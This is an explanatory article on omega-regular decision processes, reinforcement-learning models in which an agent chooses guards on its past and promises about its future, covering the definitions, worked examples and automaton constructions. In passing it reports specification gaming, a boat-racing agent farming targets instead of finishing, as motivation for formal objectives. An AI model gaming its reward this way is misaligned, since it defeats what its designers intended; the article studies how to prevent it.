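# Omega-regular decision processes: the work of Ashutosh Trivedi and coauthors on environments that respond to the past and to promises

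## The problem the authors address and the work they build on

An omega-regular decision process (ODP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices in an uncertain environment. The outcome and reward of each choice may depend on what has happened so far and on a promise the agent makes about its entire future. An agent that breaks its promises loses everything it has earned. Ernst Moritz Hahn, Mateo Perez, Sven Schewe, Fabio Somenzi, Ashutosh Trivedi and Dominik Wojtczak introduced the model in *Omega-Regular Decision Processes*, a paper for the 2024 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Earlier models already let the environment respond to the past. The paper adds the promises and a method for translating them into a problem that existing planning and learning algorithms can handle.

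At the University of Colorado Boulder, where he is an associate professor in computer science, Trivedi combines reinforcement learning, game theory and software analysis with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying what a system does.

### Decision processes and rewards

The standard model of decision making under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which a gambler starts with 5 units of money and wants to reach 7. The state is her current wealth, and the action is the size of her next bet, which can be one, two or three units, within certain limits. She wins each bet with probability 1/2, and play stops when she has 0 or 7 units.

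A strategy, also called a policy, is a rule for picking the next action based on the history so far, such as "bet two units whenever the rules allow it, otherwise one". To compare strategies, the designer assigns a reward to each step, say 1 for arriving at 7 and 0 for everything else, and uses the expected discounted reward. This is the average value of r₁ + λr₂ + λ²r₃ + …, where rᵢ is the reward at step i and λ is a factor below 1. With λ = 0.9, a win on the first bet is worth 1, on the second 0.9 and on the third 0.81. Since the bets are fair, the gambler's expected wealth never changes, and every strategy that plays to the end reaches 7 with the same probability, 5/7. The expected discounted reward still differs between these strategies, because it is higher for those that tend to win early.

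Standard algorithms compute the best strategy efficiently if the probabilities are known. Otherwise, the agent can use reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, observes the resulting states and rewards, and gradually improves its strategy. Some methods, such as Q-learning, estimate how good each action is in each state without estimating the probabilities.

### When the current state is not enough

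All of this relies on the Markov assumption, that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. But the gambler also quits if her wealth drops to one unit more than once. Her current wealth does not show whether this has happened before, so the state alone no longer determines whether she has failed. Such a model, in which the past matters, is non-Markovian.

History can affect the reward or the dynamics, meaning the probabilities of the next state. Brafman and De Giacomo (2019), in *Regular Decision Processes*, give examples of both. A robot should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if its owner asked for some earlier. Here the past changes only the reward. A car is more likely to skid if it has rained with no sunshine since, and a person is more likely to get into a restricted area after obtaining permission. In these cases the past changes the dynamics.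 The distinction separates two families of models. A reward machine is a small automaton that reads events and gives rewards according to its internal state. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, point out that it makes only the reward depend on history and leaves the dynamics Markovian.

The obvious remedy is to enlarge the state. The gambler needs only one extra bit, which records an earlier visit to one unit. Brafman and De Giacomo object to relying on this because the state may be fixed in advance, as in a robot whose designer chose its internal representation without knowing where it would work. They add that even when the designer can change the state, the history-dependent rule may be far easier to write down than the equivalent Markovian model, which can be exponentially larger.

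### Why a reward is hard to write

*Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2024) starts from the practical difficulty of turning a designer's intention into a number for each step, when in an MDP that number may depend only on the current step. Hahn and colleagues cite the literature on specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward through behaviour the designer did not want. In *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023), the same six authors describe a well-known case in which a boat-racing game rewarded hitting targets but not finishing the race, on the assumption that the agent would naturally finish.

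Their other example is more instructive because its reward looks sensible. A robot patrols four corner rooms, A, B, C and D, and earns a reward for each completed round. An electrical wire dangles between A and B. The robot can go the long way, reaching B through D and C and then retracing its steps, or it can try to fix the wire, which wrecks the robot with probability 1/5 and otherwise opens the short circuit. If the rooms are equally spaced, a short round takes four legs and a safe one takes six. With a discount factor close to 1, the better plan is the one with more expected rounds per leg, which is 4/5 × 1/4 = 1/5 for the risky plan and 1/6 for the safe one. So a robot that maximises expected reward will risk being wrecked. Hahn and colleagues attribute this to the difference between maximising expected reward and maximising the probability of earning any. A large enough penalty for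 wrecking the robot would also fix this case, but the designer would have to calculate its size from distances and probabilities that, in reinforcement learning, are usually unknown at the start.

Researchers have responded by writing the objective in a formal language and having a program generate the rewards. Hahn and colleagues compare writing rewards by hand to programming in assembly language, and writing a formal specification to using a compiler. During learning, an interpreter monitors the agent's actions and rewards it according to the specification.

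Hahn and colleagues object to this arrangement in their 2024 paper. They write that the interface is convenient for the programmer but opaque to the agent, and that it limits the agent's agency in claiming rewards for its actions. The agent receives numbers from a monitor and cannot state which condition it means to satisfy. They propose letting the agent declare an intention to the environment and collect a reward based on that declaration. They posit, without testing this, that the agent's behaviour will then be easier to explain. Their complaint applies less to their own 2023 reward machines than to earlier ones, because the 2023 machines already leave some of the automaton's choices to the agent.

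### Regular decision processes

The authors extend the regular decision process (RDP) of Brafman and De Giacomo. In general, a non-Markovian process can depend on the history in any way, so it may have no finite description, and *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) notes that dependence on an unlimited history prevents efficient learning. An RDP restricts the dependence to regular properties, those that a finite automaton can check by reading the history once from beginning to end.

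The designer writes transitions as rules. Each rule has a formula about the past, an action, the variables that the action affects, and the probabilities of their new values. At most one rule for a given action may apply to any history. In one of the paper's examples, a car drives from A to B. If it has rained and then frozen, and has stayed very cold since, the car arrives damaged with probability 0.1 and fails to arrive with probability 0.1. If it has only rained and has not warmed up since, each of these probabilities falls to 0.01. Reward rules similarly pair a formula with a number, such as 10 for delivering coffee that Ann has asked for, and the agent receives the sum of the numbers for all formulas that the history satisfies.

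Regular properties can depend on events arbitrarily far in the past, which a model that remembers only the last k states cannot capture. But they cannot depend on an unbounded count, because a finite automaton cannot keep one. For example, no RDP can reward a robot for serving exactly as many cups of coffee as people have requested.

To solve an RDP, Brafman and De Giacomo build one automaton for each formula and run them all alongside the process. Combining the original state with the current states of the automata gives the state of an ordinary MDP, which standard algorithms can solve. In the worst case, the size of an automaton is doubly exponential in the length of its formula, but in practice the automata are often compact.

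*Regular decision processes* (Brafman and De Giacomo, 2024), the journal version of this work, describes RDPs as an intermediate model between MDPs and partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent sees only part of the true state. An RDP amounts to a POMDP whose hidden part is a regular function of what the agent has observed. This makes it much easier to solve than a general POMDP, for which finding an optimal strategy over an infinite horizon is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. The 2024 ODP paper, however, describes RDPs as having exactly the expressive power of finite MDPs. The two descriptions are compatible because an RDP can describe environments that an MDP with the same observable variables cannot, but an MDP with added states can describe them too. The RDP's remaining advantage is that its description is shorter and more readable.

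Learning an unknown RDP is harder than solving a known one, because the agent must discover the automaton as well as the probabilities. Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, reduced the number of samples needed to learn from recorded data in environments with simple language structure. But recorded data can fail to identify the right model, however much of it there is. Murjani and Patel describe a maze in which one candidate model tracks an early cue and another does not. A policy that always waits, and never runs to the end of the corridor, produces identical data under both models. The condition that earlier guarantees for offline learning rely on failed in three of their four test environments. ODPs avoid this difficulty by assuming that the automata for the past and for the promises are part of the model's definition.

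### Properties of infinite sequences

A promise about the future has no natural end point, so it calls for properties of infinite sequences. An omega-regular property is one that a finite automaton can check on such sequences. Many of them can be written in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose main operators are F (eventually), G (always from now on) and U (until). Three formulas give the flavour:

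- GF a: at every point, a still lies ahead, so a happens infinitely often. The 2024 paper's main example is a robot that has to keep returning to a clean lab and a dirty lab, which takes two conditions of this form.
- FG ¬b: from some point on, b never happens again. The same robot may re-enter its starting location only finitely many times.
- ¬a U c: no a until c, and c must eventually happen. For the gambler, "not poor until rich" means reaching 7 units without ever falling to one.

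A finite record can settle the third formula, which stays true once c occurs in time. No finite record can settle the first two, because a may stop however often it has happened, and b may return however long it has been absent. A condition on the history therefore cannot replace a promise.

An automaton reading an infinite sequence never reaches a last state, so acceptance depends on what it does infinitely often. A Büchi automaton has certain accepting transitions, and it accepts a sequence if some run takes accepting transitions infinitely often. For GF a, one state is enough, with an accepting loop for "a" and a non-accepting loop for "no a". For FG ¬b, the automaton must guess when b has stopped occurring. It waits in one state and jumps to a second when it makes that guess. In the second state, every step without b is accepting, and any b ends the run. The automaton accepts the sequence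 if at least one possible guess is correct.

A universal co-Büchi automaton (UCA) has rejecting transitions and accepts a sequence only if no run takes them infinitely often. For example, replacing a by b in the one-state machine for GF a and making its accepting loop rejecting gives a UCA for FG ¬b. It accepts exactly the sequences in which b happens finitely often, without guessing. In general, a diagram read as a UCA accepts exactly the sequences it would reject as a Büchi automaton. ODPs use UCAs to represent promises, which makes it easy to check many promises together.

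### The group's earlier papers

The six authors had been working on such objectives for five years before they proposed ODPs. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018, conference version 2019) showed how to derive rewards from an omega-regular objective so that ordinary learning algorithms maximise the probability of satisfying it. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019, conference version 2020) characterised the automata whose nondeterministic choices an agent can make step by step, without seeing the future, and still achieve the best possible probability of success. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (2021) dealt with several objectives in strict order of importance, where the second counts only among strategies that are best for the first. The tool *Mungojerrie* (2023)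 combined the translations, the learning algorithms and a checker for the learned strategies. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, from later that year, attached discounted rewards to a Büchi automaton and gave satisfying the automaton priority over collecting the rewards.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi have since continued in this direction with other coauthors in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the discounted reward with a long-run average. In all of these papers the environment is Markovian, meaning that its next state depends only on the current state and move. It is an MDP or, in some uses of Mungojerrie, a two-player game. The history matters only for judging or rewarding what the agent does.

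## How the model works: guards on the past and promises about the future

At every step in an ODP, the agent picks three things: a guard, which is a condition that its history must meet; an action; and a promise about everything that happens afterwards. All three can influence the next state and the agent's reward. Hahn and colleagues liken guards to retrospective memory, or remembering what has happened, and promises to prospective memory, the psychologists' term for remembering what one intends to do.

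### The definition

An ODP has nine parts. Five of them are familiar from MDPs: a finite set of states S, an initial state s₀, a set of actions A, a set AP of basic facts such as "the robot is in the clean lab", and a function L that lists the facts true in each state. The other four handle guards and promises:

- A_b is the lookback automaton. It reads the finite history, and Q_b is the set of its states.
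- A_a is the lookahead automaton, a UCA that reads the infinite future. Q_a is the set of its states.
- T: S × Q_b × A × Q_a → D(S) is the transition function. D(S) stands for the probability distributions over S, so T gives the probability of each possible next state.
- r: S × Q_b × A × Q_a → ℝ is the reward function, which gives a number.

Neither automaton has a fixed initial state. Each choice of starting state β in A_b defines a guard, which is a condition on the history, and each choice of starting state α in A_a defines a promise. At each step, the agent chooses a triple (β, a, α), where β identifies the guard, a is the action, and α identifies the promise.

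The functions T and r both take the name of the promise as an input, so the environment reacts to the promise the agent announces and not to the future itself. The probabilities and the reward are fixed as soon as the agent has chosen. Two agents that go on to behave identically can earn different rewards if only one of them made a promise.

Making a reward depend directly on the future causes problems. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a reward language that can express the rule "give a reward now if p will hold at the next step". Their program must give or withhold the reward before the next step occurs. It withholds the reward, so if p then holds, it has violated the rule. They call such allocations of reward "unnatural" and exclude them from their method. An ODP can give the reward immediately because the reward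 depends only on the agent's promise about the future, and the agent loses everything if it later breaks that promise.

To make this precise, suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and makes its i-th choice (βᵢ, aᵢ, αᵢ) in state sᵢ₋₁. The run is valid if two conditions hold for every i:

- the labels of s₀, …, sᵢ₋₁ satisfy the guard βᵢ, and
- the labels of sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, … satisfy the promise αᵢ.

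The guard covers everything up to and including the current state, and the promise starts with the next one. Each new promise adds to the earlier ones, so after a hundred steps the agent may have a hundred promises to keep.

A strategy is valid if its runs are valid with probability 1. This is slightly weaker than requiring every possible run to be valid. For example, an agent that promises to toss heads eventually, and then keeps tossing a fair coin until it does, has a valid strategy. An endless series of tails is possible, but its probability is 0. But a strategy with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a promise is not valid.

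The payoff for a broken promise is ⊥, pronounced "bottom", which is worse than any number and overrides whatever the agent has collected. Formally, only valid strategies count, and the optimal value is the supremum of their expected discounted rewards, meaning the highest value they reach or come arbitrarily close to. With a finite penalty of 1,000 instead, an agent would still accept a one-in-a-million risk of breaking its promise in exchange for a reward of 1.

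The model includes three simpler ones as special cases. If every promise is trivial, so that any future fulfils it, the ODP is an RDP. If every guard is trivial, the ODP is what Trivedi and his coauthors call a lookahead decision process. If both are trivial, it is an MDP.

Guards are easier to handle than promises, because the agent can track the lookback automaton as part of the current state, as in an RDP. Promises need a separate construction.

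### The laboratory example

Hahn and colleagues illustrate the model on a 12-by-9 grid, with the robot that has to keep returning to a clean lab and a dirty lab. After passing through the dirty area around the dirty lab, the robot must stop at a decontamination station before re-entering the clean lab. The cheaper of the two stations requires a detour. The robot earns a reward for visiting the dirty lab if it has just come from the clean one.

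The clean lab has two doors. The route through the south door is shorter, but that door has a "zapper" that the robot must disable the first time it goes through. If the robot fails to disable it, the robot stops working and cannot complete its task.

The whole specification is six lines long. Two of its formulas use operators that have not come up so far. "x since y" (written S) means that y was true at some point and x has been true ever since. "x releases y" (written R) means that y must stay true up to and including the moment when x becomes true, or forever if x never does.

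| Where | Formula | Meaning | Type | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial location | GF clean_lab ∧ GF dirty_lab | Visit both labs infinitely often | Promise | 0 |
| Initial location | FG ¬initial_location | From some point on, never come back here | Promise | −ξ |
| Dirty lab | ¬dirty_lab since clean_lab | The robot has come from the clean lab | Guard | ρ |
| Dirty area | decontamination releases ¬clean_lab | Stay out of the clean lab until decontamination | Promise | 0 |
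| Cheaper station | true | No condition | None | −f₁ |
| Dearer station | true | No condition | None | −f₂ |

The cost ξ is positive, and the fees satisfy 0 < f₁ < f₂ < ρ. The guard stops the robot from stepping in and out of the dirty lab to collect ρ each time. The robot could keep its promise in the dirty area without decontaminating if it stayed away from the clean lab forever, but its first promise requires it to return there, so it has to visit a station.

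The promises also rule out the south door. Suppose that the safe route is worth 100 in expected discounted reward, that the short route is worth 120 once the robot has disabled the zapper, and that the attempt fails with probability 0.01. Trying the south door is then worth about 0.99 × 120 = 118.8, so a robot that only maximised expected reward would try it. But a failed attempt disables the robot, which then never visits the labs again. The attempt therefore breaks the first promise with probability 0.01, so no strategy that includes it is valid. The robot with the dangling wire faced the same trade-off, but here the designer does not have to calculate a penalty.

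Hahn and colleagues write that the example needs no lookbacks, although they list the condition for earning ρ as a guard. They may mean that no guard has to restrict the robot's movements. They add that the promise in the dirty area could become a guard on the entrance to the clean lab. That would make sense, because by the time the robot reaches the door, whether it has decontaminated is a fact about its past.

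The example also leaves out an important feature of the model, the ability to choose between promises or turn one down. Each promise in the example is attached to a place, and the robot makes it automatically on leaving that place.

### Why there may be no best strategy

In the paper's second example, an agent chooses the letter a or b at each step, earning 1 for a and 0 for b. With each choice, it promises that b will occur infinitely often.

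Let λ = 0.9. Playing a forever would earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, but it breaks the promise. Playing a for n steps and then b forever keeps the promise and earns 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is about 9.90 for n = 44. This total increases with n and gets arbitrarily close to 10, so the optimal value is 10.

No valid strategy earns an expected 10, however, because the agent would have to play a at every step with probability 1, and then b would never occur. Neither more memory nor randomness helps. An agent that plays b with probability 0.01 at each step keeps its promise with probability 1, without remembering anything, but it earns only 9.9. Trivedi and his coauthors therefore look for ε-optimal strategies, which come within a chosen margin ε of the optimal value. In 2023 Hahn and colleagues had already used the same example to show that their reward machines may have no optimal strategy.

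Such a strategy works only if the agent sticks to it. After playing action a 44 times, the agent faces the same situation as at the start, so playing it another 44 times again looks better than switching to b. An agent that replanned every time it reached that point would never play b.

A loan, which is not one of the paper's examples, shows the problem in a more familiar setting. An agent receives 5 units if it promises to repay eventually, and repaying costs 6. With λ = 0.9, repaying after k steps gives a total of 5 − 6 × 0.9ᵏ:

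| Steps until repayment | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted total | −0.40 | 0.14 | 1.46 | 2.91 | 4.27 | 4.97 |

The agent can always increase its total by repaying later. The total approaches 5 but never reaches it, because an agent that never repays receives ⊥. Such a promise is worth almost nothing to a lender who discounts at the same rate, since the borrower can make the present value of the repayment as small as it likes.

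The designer can ensure that a best strategy exists by adding a deadline to the promise. If the agent must promise to repay within five steps, its best plan is to repay at the last moment and earn about 1.46. If it must repay after one step, taking the loan would lose it 0.40, so it does better to refuse. Both promises are omega-regular, because a finite automaton can count to five.

Hahn and colleagues write that strategies which keep postponing are "seldom practically satisfactory", and their remedy is to reward progress. In the laboratory, the robot therefore earns ρ for each round, which may seem redundant because it has already promised to make the round. But ρ gives it a reason not to delay. Without ρ, the robot would only pay a fee for each round, so it would gain by putting off the next one.

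For this remedy, the paper requires only that the fees be smaller than ρ, which is not always enough. Suppose that ρ is 10, the fees are 4 and 5, and the robot needs at least ten steps to get from a station to its next reward. With λ = 0.9, that reward is worth at most 10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 when the fee is due, so the robot would still do better to wait. Although promises spare the designer from calculating a penalty for failure, the designer still has to set rewards that prevent delay. This requires comparing the fees with the discounted reward, which depends on distances.

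Another option is to change the logic. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) uses a version of LTL in which events count for less the later they happen. If all operators use the same discount factor, the formulas translate into finite reward machines, and finite memory is enough for an optimal strategy. The drawback is that discounting turns the formula into another quantity to maximise, whereas a promise in an ODP is a strict requirement.

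### What promises add to expressive power

An RDP always has an optimal strategy, because it translates into a finite MDP whose optimal strategies carry over to the RDP. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) recall the standard result that every MDP with discounted rewards has an optimal strategy that always takes the same action in the same state.

The a/b example has no optimal strategy, so there is no general way to translate ODPs into finite MDPs with a single discounted reward so that strategies correspond and keep their values. This is an inference from these results, not one of the paper's theorems. The condition about strategies is essential, because an MDP with one state and a reward of 1 per step has the same optimal value as the a/b example, 10. But its only strategy corresponds to playing *a* forever, which is not valid.

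The inference fits what *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) describes as a well-known result, that no translation from LTL to discounted rewards preserves optimality. To preserve it, the strategies that maximise the rewards would also have to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. The paper's intuitive explanation is that discounted rewards cannot capture tasks with an infinite horizon, such as reaching a goal at some point or staying safe forever.

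The same paper proves that a translation to long-run average rewards does exist, as long as a reward machine with finite memory assigns the rewards. Rewards that depend only on the current transition are not enough. The paper's example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Under such rewards, a car that visits once and then drives the same loop as a car that never visits earns the same average.

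Average rewards also remove the difficulty in the a/b example. An agent that plays b at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and a otherwise, plays b infinitely often, but so rarely that its long-run average is 1, the highest possible. This strategy needs unlimited memory because the gaps keep growing. Kazemi and colleagues, who combine average rewards with an omega-regular objective, prove that finite memory is enough to come within any chosen margin of the best average. Their proof covers objectives such as GF b, which stay satisfied whatever finite sequence comes first. The a/b example therefore lacks an optimum under discounting because the promise concerns the infinite future, while discounting gives the distant future almost no weight.

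The authors do translate ODPs into finite MDPs, but with a lexicographic objective, in which keeping the promises comes before collecting discounted reward.

### Promises as commitments

With the reward machines of 2023, the designer sets one omega-regular objective for the entire run. In an ODP, the agent can accept a different promise at each transition in return for a higher reward or a better chance of reaching a good state, and it has to keep only the promises it accepts.

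One could also write the loan as a single global objective, "whenever the agent borrows, it repays later", if the labels record when the agent borrows. Hahn and colleagues did something similar in 2023 in a small experiment called "promises", which had 16 states. The agent could receive advances in return for promising to meet an obligation, and the objective encoded that obligation. The method for solving ODPs also combines all promises into one objective. Compared with the reward machines of 2023, ODPs mainly offer a more direct way to describe such bargains.

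The two models also differ when some risk of failure is unavoidable. If the south door were the only entrance to the clean lab, then with a reward machine, the best strategy would still be the one most likely to succeed. Under the definition of an ODP, no strategy would be valid, so a robot that fails with probability 0.01 would be no better than one that fails with probability 0.5.

In the 2023 paper, Hahn and colleagues suggest that their reward machines can model Ulysses contracts, which are decisions by which an agent restricts the tempting but irrational choices of its future self. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the sirens without steering towards them. Hahn and colleagues treat the requirement to visit certain states infinitely often as the contract and the immediate rewards as the temptations.

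The comparison arguably suits ODPs better, because there the agent can bind itself, as Ulysses did, whereas the designer of a reward machine imposes the contract. But a promise in an ODP restricts the agent less than the rope restricted Ulysses. In the a/b example, the agent can give in to temptation at any particular step, and it breaks its promise only if it gives in at every step from some point on.

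Hahn and colleagues have not tested their claim that promises will make an agent's behaviour more transparent and easier to explain. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* makes a similar case for logical objectives in general, arguing that it is hard to see the overall intent of a strategy that comes from step-by-step rewards.

The idea is plausible for promises like the one to repay within 5 steps. An observer who knows that the agent has made this promise, and that its strategy is valid, can predict that it will repay within that time. A promise to repay eventually is much less informative, since the agent could keep it by repaying in one step or in a million. When the designer attaches the promises to places, as in the laboratory, an observer learns from them what the designer wants, but not what the agent has decided. An experiment could test the claim by measuring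 whether people predict an agent's behaviour more accurately when they can see its promises.

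## Turning promises into an automaton with finite memory

To solve an ODP, Hahn and colleagues convert it into an ordinary finite MDP whose state also records what the agent must remember. Guards take little work to convert, but promises take two steps, and the second can make the automaton exponentially larger.

### Removing the guards

Each guard corresponds to a starting state of the lookback automaton. Because the automaton is deterministic, the history so far leads from that starting state to a single current state. The converted process stores one current state per guard and updates them all after every step. The agent may choose a guard whenever its stored state is accepting. Hahn and colleagues credit this result to a 2021 paper by Abadi and Brafman. An optimal strategy needs only finite memory when translated back to the original process.

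The gambler has eight possible levels of wealth, and one extra bit records whether the gambler's wealth was one unit at an earlier step, so there are at most 16 states. The increase can be much larger with many guards. If a lookback automaton has k states and each of them serves as a guard, the stored list can take up to kᵏ values.

### Collecting the promises

The same method fails for promises. The agent adds a new promise at every step, so a list with one entry per promise would grow forever. The history also never shows whether the agent keeps a promise such as "visit the clean lab infinitely often".

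The first step is to merge all the promises into a single requirement. Hahn and colleagues add one fresh state, here called c, to the lookahead automaton. The resulting collection automaton reads pairs, each consisting of the facts that hold at the current step and the promise the agent has just made. From c, a run can do one of two things:

- stay in c, or
- start checking the new promise, by moving to wherever the lookahead automaton would go from that promise's starting state.

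A run that has left c never returns, and it ignores all later promises.

The collection automaton is a UCA, so it accepts only if no run takes rejecting transitions infinitely often. One run stays in c forever, and it is not rejecting because the loop on c is not a rejecting transition. Every other run leaves c at some step and from then on checks the promise made at that step. If the agent breaks that promise, the lookahead automaton has a rejecting run, and the collection automaton has one too, which waits in c until that step and then follows the same transitions. Conversely, any rejecting run left c at some step, and the agent broke the promise it made there. So the collection automaton accepts exactly when the agent keeps every promise. It has only one more state than the lookahead automaton, however many promises the agent makes.

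Hahn and colleagues chose universal co-Büchi automata (UCAs) because a UCA requires every run to be good and the agent has to keep every promise, so the two requirements combine into one. A Büchi automaton requires only one good run, so checking many promises would mean finding a good run for each of them. That would take an alternating automaton, which mixes "for every" and "there is", and Hahn and colleagues note that it would add another exponential to the construction. UCAs are no harder for the designer to obtain, because standard tools can translate the negation of an LTL formula into a Büchi automaton, and the same diagram read as a UCA accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula.

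### Automata that are good for MDPs

The collection automaton's acceptance condition depends on all of its runs, so the agent cannot meet it by controlling a single run. The second step therefore converts the collection automaton into a Büchi automaton, which needs only one accepting run. The agent then acts in the product of the MDP and this Büchi automaton. Each product state (s, q) pairs a process state s with an automaton state q, and at each step the agent chooses both an action and the automaton's next state. The agent succeeds if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often.

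The agent has to make the automaton's choices without seeing the future, which can lower its probability of success. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) gives a small example. A process produces the letter a and then repeats either a or b forever, one with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3. The automaton accepts both sequences, so the true probability of success is 1. But it must commit to one of them after the first letter. In the product, the agent makes that choice before it knows which letter will follow, so it succeeds with probability 2/3 at best.

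The true probability is called semantic, and the best probability in the product is called syntactic. In an earlier paper, Hahn and colleagues defined an automaton as good for MDPs if the two are equal in every finite MDP. Deterministic automata always meet this definition because they have no choices to resolve. But deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every omega-regular property. Deterministic automata with more complex acceptance conditions can, but those conditions have no natural translation into rewards.

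### The rank-based construction

Because a UCA and a Büchi automaton with the same diagram accept opposite sequences, converting the collection automaton amounts to complementation, which means building an automaton that accepts exactly what another one rejects. Hahn and colleagues adapt a complementation method that Schewe published in 2009. Their automaton works in two phases with a single guess in between:

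1. **Subset phase.** The automaton records the set S of all states that runs of the collection automaton could have reached. There is nothing to choose except when to leave this phase.
2. **Guess.** At a moment of its choosing, the agent moves to the second phase and gives every state in S a whole number, its rank.
3. **Ranked phase.** From here on, the automaton is deterministic. Its states have the form (S, O, f, i), where f is the ranking, i is an even rank under inspection, and O contains the states that still have to leave that rank.

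Ranks never rise along a run. A rejecting transition lowers an odd rank by one and leaves an even rank unchanged. If several runs reach a state at once, the state takes the lowest of their resulting ranks. The highest rank must be odd, and every smaller odd number must be the rank of some state. If a step violates this rule, the automaton blocks.

When O becomes empty, the automaton takes an accepting transition, called a breakpoint. It then moves to the next even rank, returning to 0 after the highest one, and fills O with the states of that rank.

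Since ranks can only fall, every infinite run eventually settles at some rank. A run that settles at an odd rank takes no more rejecting transitions, because the next one would lower its rank. A run that settles at an even rank stays in O once the inspection reaches that rank, so there are no more breakpoints. Infinitely many breakpoints therefore mean that every run eventually settles at an odd rank, so the agent has kept all its promises.

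### An example with two kinds of promise

The following example is not from the paper. An agent alternately promises "eventually r" and "eventually t", and keeps each promise one step later. The lookahead automaton has a state R for the first kind of promise and a state T for the second. State R has a rejecting loop for every step without r, and its run ends when r occurs. State T works the same way for t. In the ranked phase, c has rank 1 and the other states have rank 0, so i is always 0. The agent makes its guess at step 1.

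| Step | New promise | What occurs | S afterwards | O afterwards | Breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | eventually r | neither | {c, R} | empty | no |
| 2 | eventually t | r | {c, T} | {T} | yes |
| 3 | eventually r | t | {c, R} | {R} | yes |
| 4 | eventually t | r | {c, T} | {T} | yes |

After every step, at least one promise is still open. An automaton that accepted only when no promises were open would therefore reject this agent, even though it keeps every promise. The set O avoids this problem by tracking only the promises that were open at the last breakpoint. At step 3, t occurs and removes T from O. The new promise of r does not delay the breakpoint, because the automaton adds R to O only afterwards. If r never occurred after step 3, R would stay in O forever and there would be no further breakpoints.

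Suppose r does not occur for a hundred steps. The agent makes about fifty promises of r in that time, but S needs to contain R only once, because the next r will fulfil all of them. Finite memory is therefore enough. In the ranked phase, each of R and T is absent, open but not tracked, or tracked, which gives at most 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. The subset phase adds at most four more, so 13 states suffice for any number of promises.

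Promises of the same kind need separate states only if they differ in what remains to be done. For the promise to repay a loan within five steps, the automaton needs a state for each number of steps left, and S records which of these deadlines are running. Hahn and colleagues show that for promises of this type, which the agent can only break at a definite moment, the construction needs no ranks and reduces to tracking the set S.

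### Why a single guess is enough

For other promises, the timing of the guess matters. The laboratory robot promises to re-enter its initial location only finitely often. Choosing a ranking for this promise amounts to predicting that the robot will not return there. If the agent guesses too early and the robot goes back, the automaton can no longer accept. The agent can safely wait, because the subset phase keeps all the information it needs to choose a ranking later.

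The agent can wait because a run of a finite MDP ends up, with probability 1, in an end-component, a part of the MDP in which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. Schewe and colleagues explain that the same states and choices then keep recurring, which gives the agent unlimited further opportunities to resolve the automaton's choices correctly.

The proof that the construction is good for MDPs is based on a game version of this idea that Hahn and colleagues developed for the earlier paper. One player, the spoiler, moves through an automaton known to be good for MDPs. Her opponent, the verifier, has to follow with the same letters in the automaton under test and needs an accepting run whenever the spoiler has one.

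In the ordinary version of this game, the verifier can lose even if his automaton is good for MDPs. For example, an automaton for the property "a infinitely often or b infinitely often" might have to commit to one of the letters. The spoiler can wait until the verifier has committed and then play only the other letter. An MDP does not respond to the agent's commitments in this way, so the modified game requires the spoiler to declare at some point which transitions she will take infinitely often. After that she may take no others. The verifier can wait for this declaration before he commits.

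For the promise automaton, the spoiler plays on a deterministic Streett automaton, whose acceptance condition is a list of rules of the form "if this happens infinitely often, so does that". Its states are trees that record how the runs of the collection automaton have branched. The verifier stays in the subset phase until the spoiler makes her declaration. He can then tell which nodes of the tree will remain for good, and he computes the ranks from them. Hahn and colleagues prove that he always wins this way. Since the two automata accept the same sequences, the new one is good for MDPs.

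Automata with two deterministic phases and one jump between them are called strongly limit deterministic. This shape alone does not make an automaton good for MDPs. Hahn and colleagues give a counterexample that can accept every sequence, but only if the agent correctly predicts the next letter when it jumps. If the letters come from fair coin flips, the agent succeeds with probability 1/2 instead of 1. Waiting to jump does not help, because every flip is equally uncertain. The right ranking, by contrast, depends on what will keep recurring, which the agent can know once it has settled in an end-component.

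The proof also covers older complementation methods. The rank-based algorithms of Kupferman and Vardi (2001), Friedgut, Kupferman and Vardi (2006), and Schewe (2009) produce automata that accept the same sequences as the new one and contain all its transitions. The agent can therefore achieve with these automata whatever it can achieve with the new one, so designers can use existing software. Hahn and colleagues still recommend their own construction, because unnecessary choices make reinforcement learning less efficient.

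### How hard the problem is

Once the guards are gone, finding a near-optimal strategy takes time polynomial in the size of the process. The time is exponential in the size of the lookahead automaton and doubly exponential in the length of an LTL formula that describes the promises. A large laboratory with a few simple promises is therefore much easier to handle than a small one with complicated promises.

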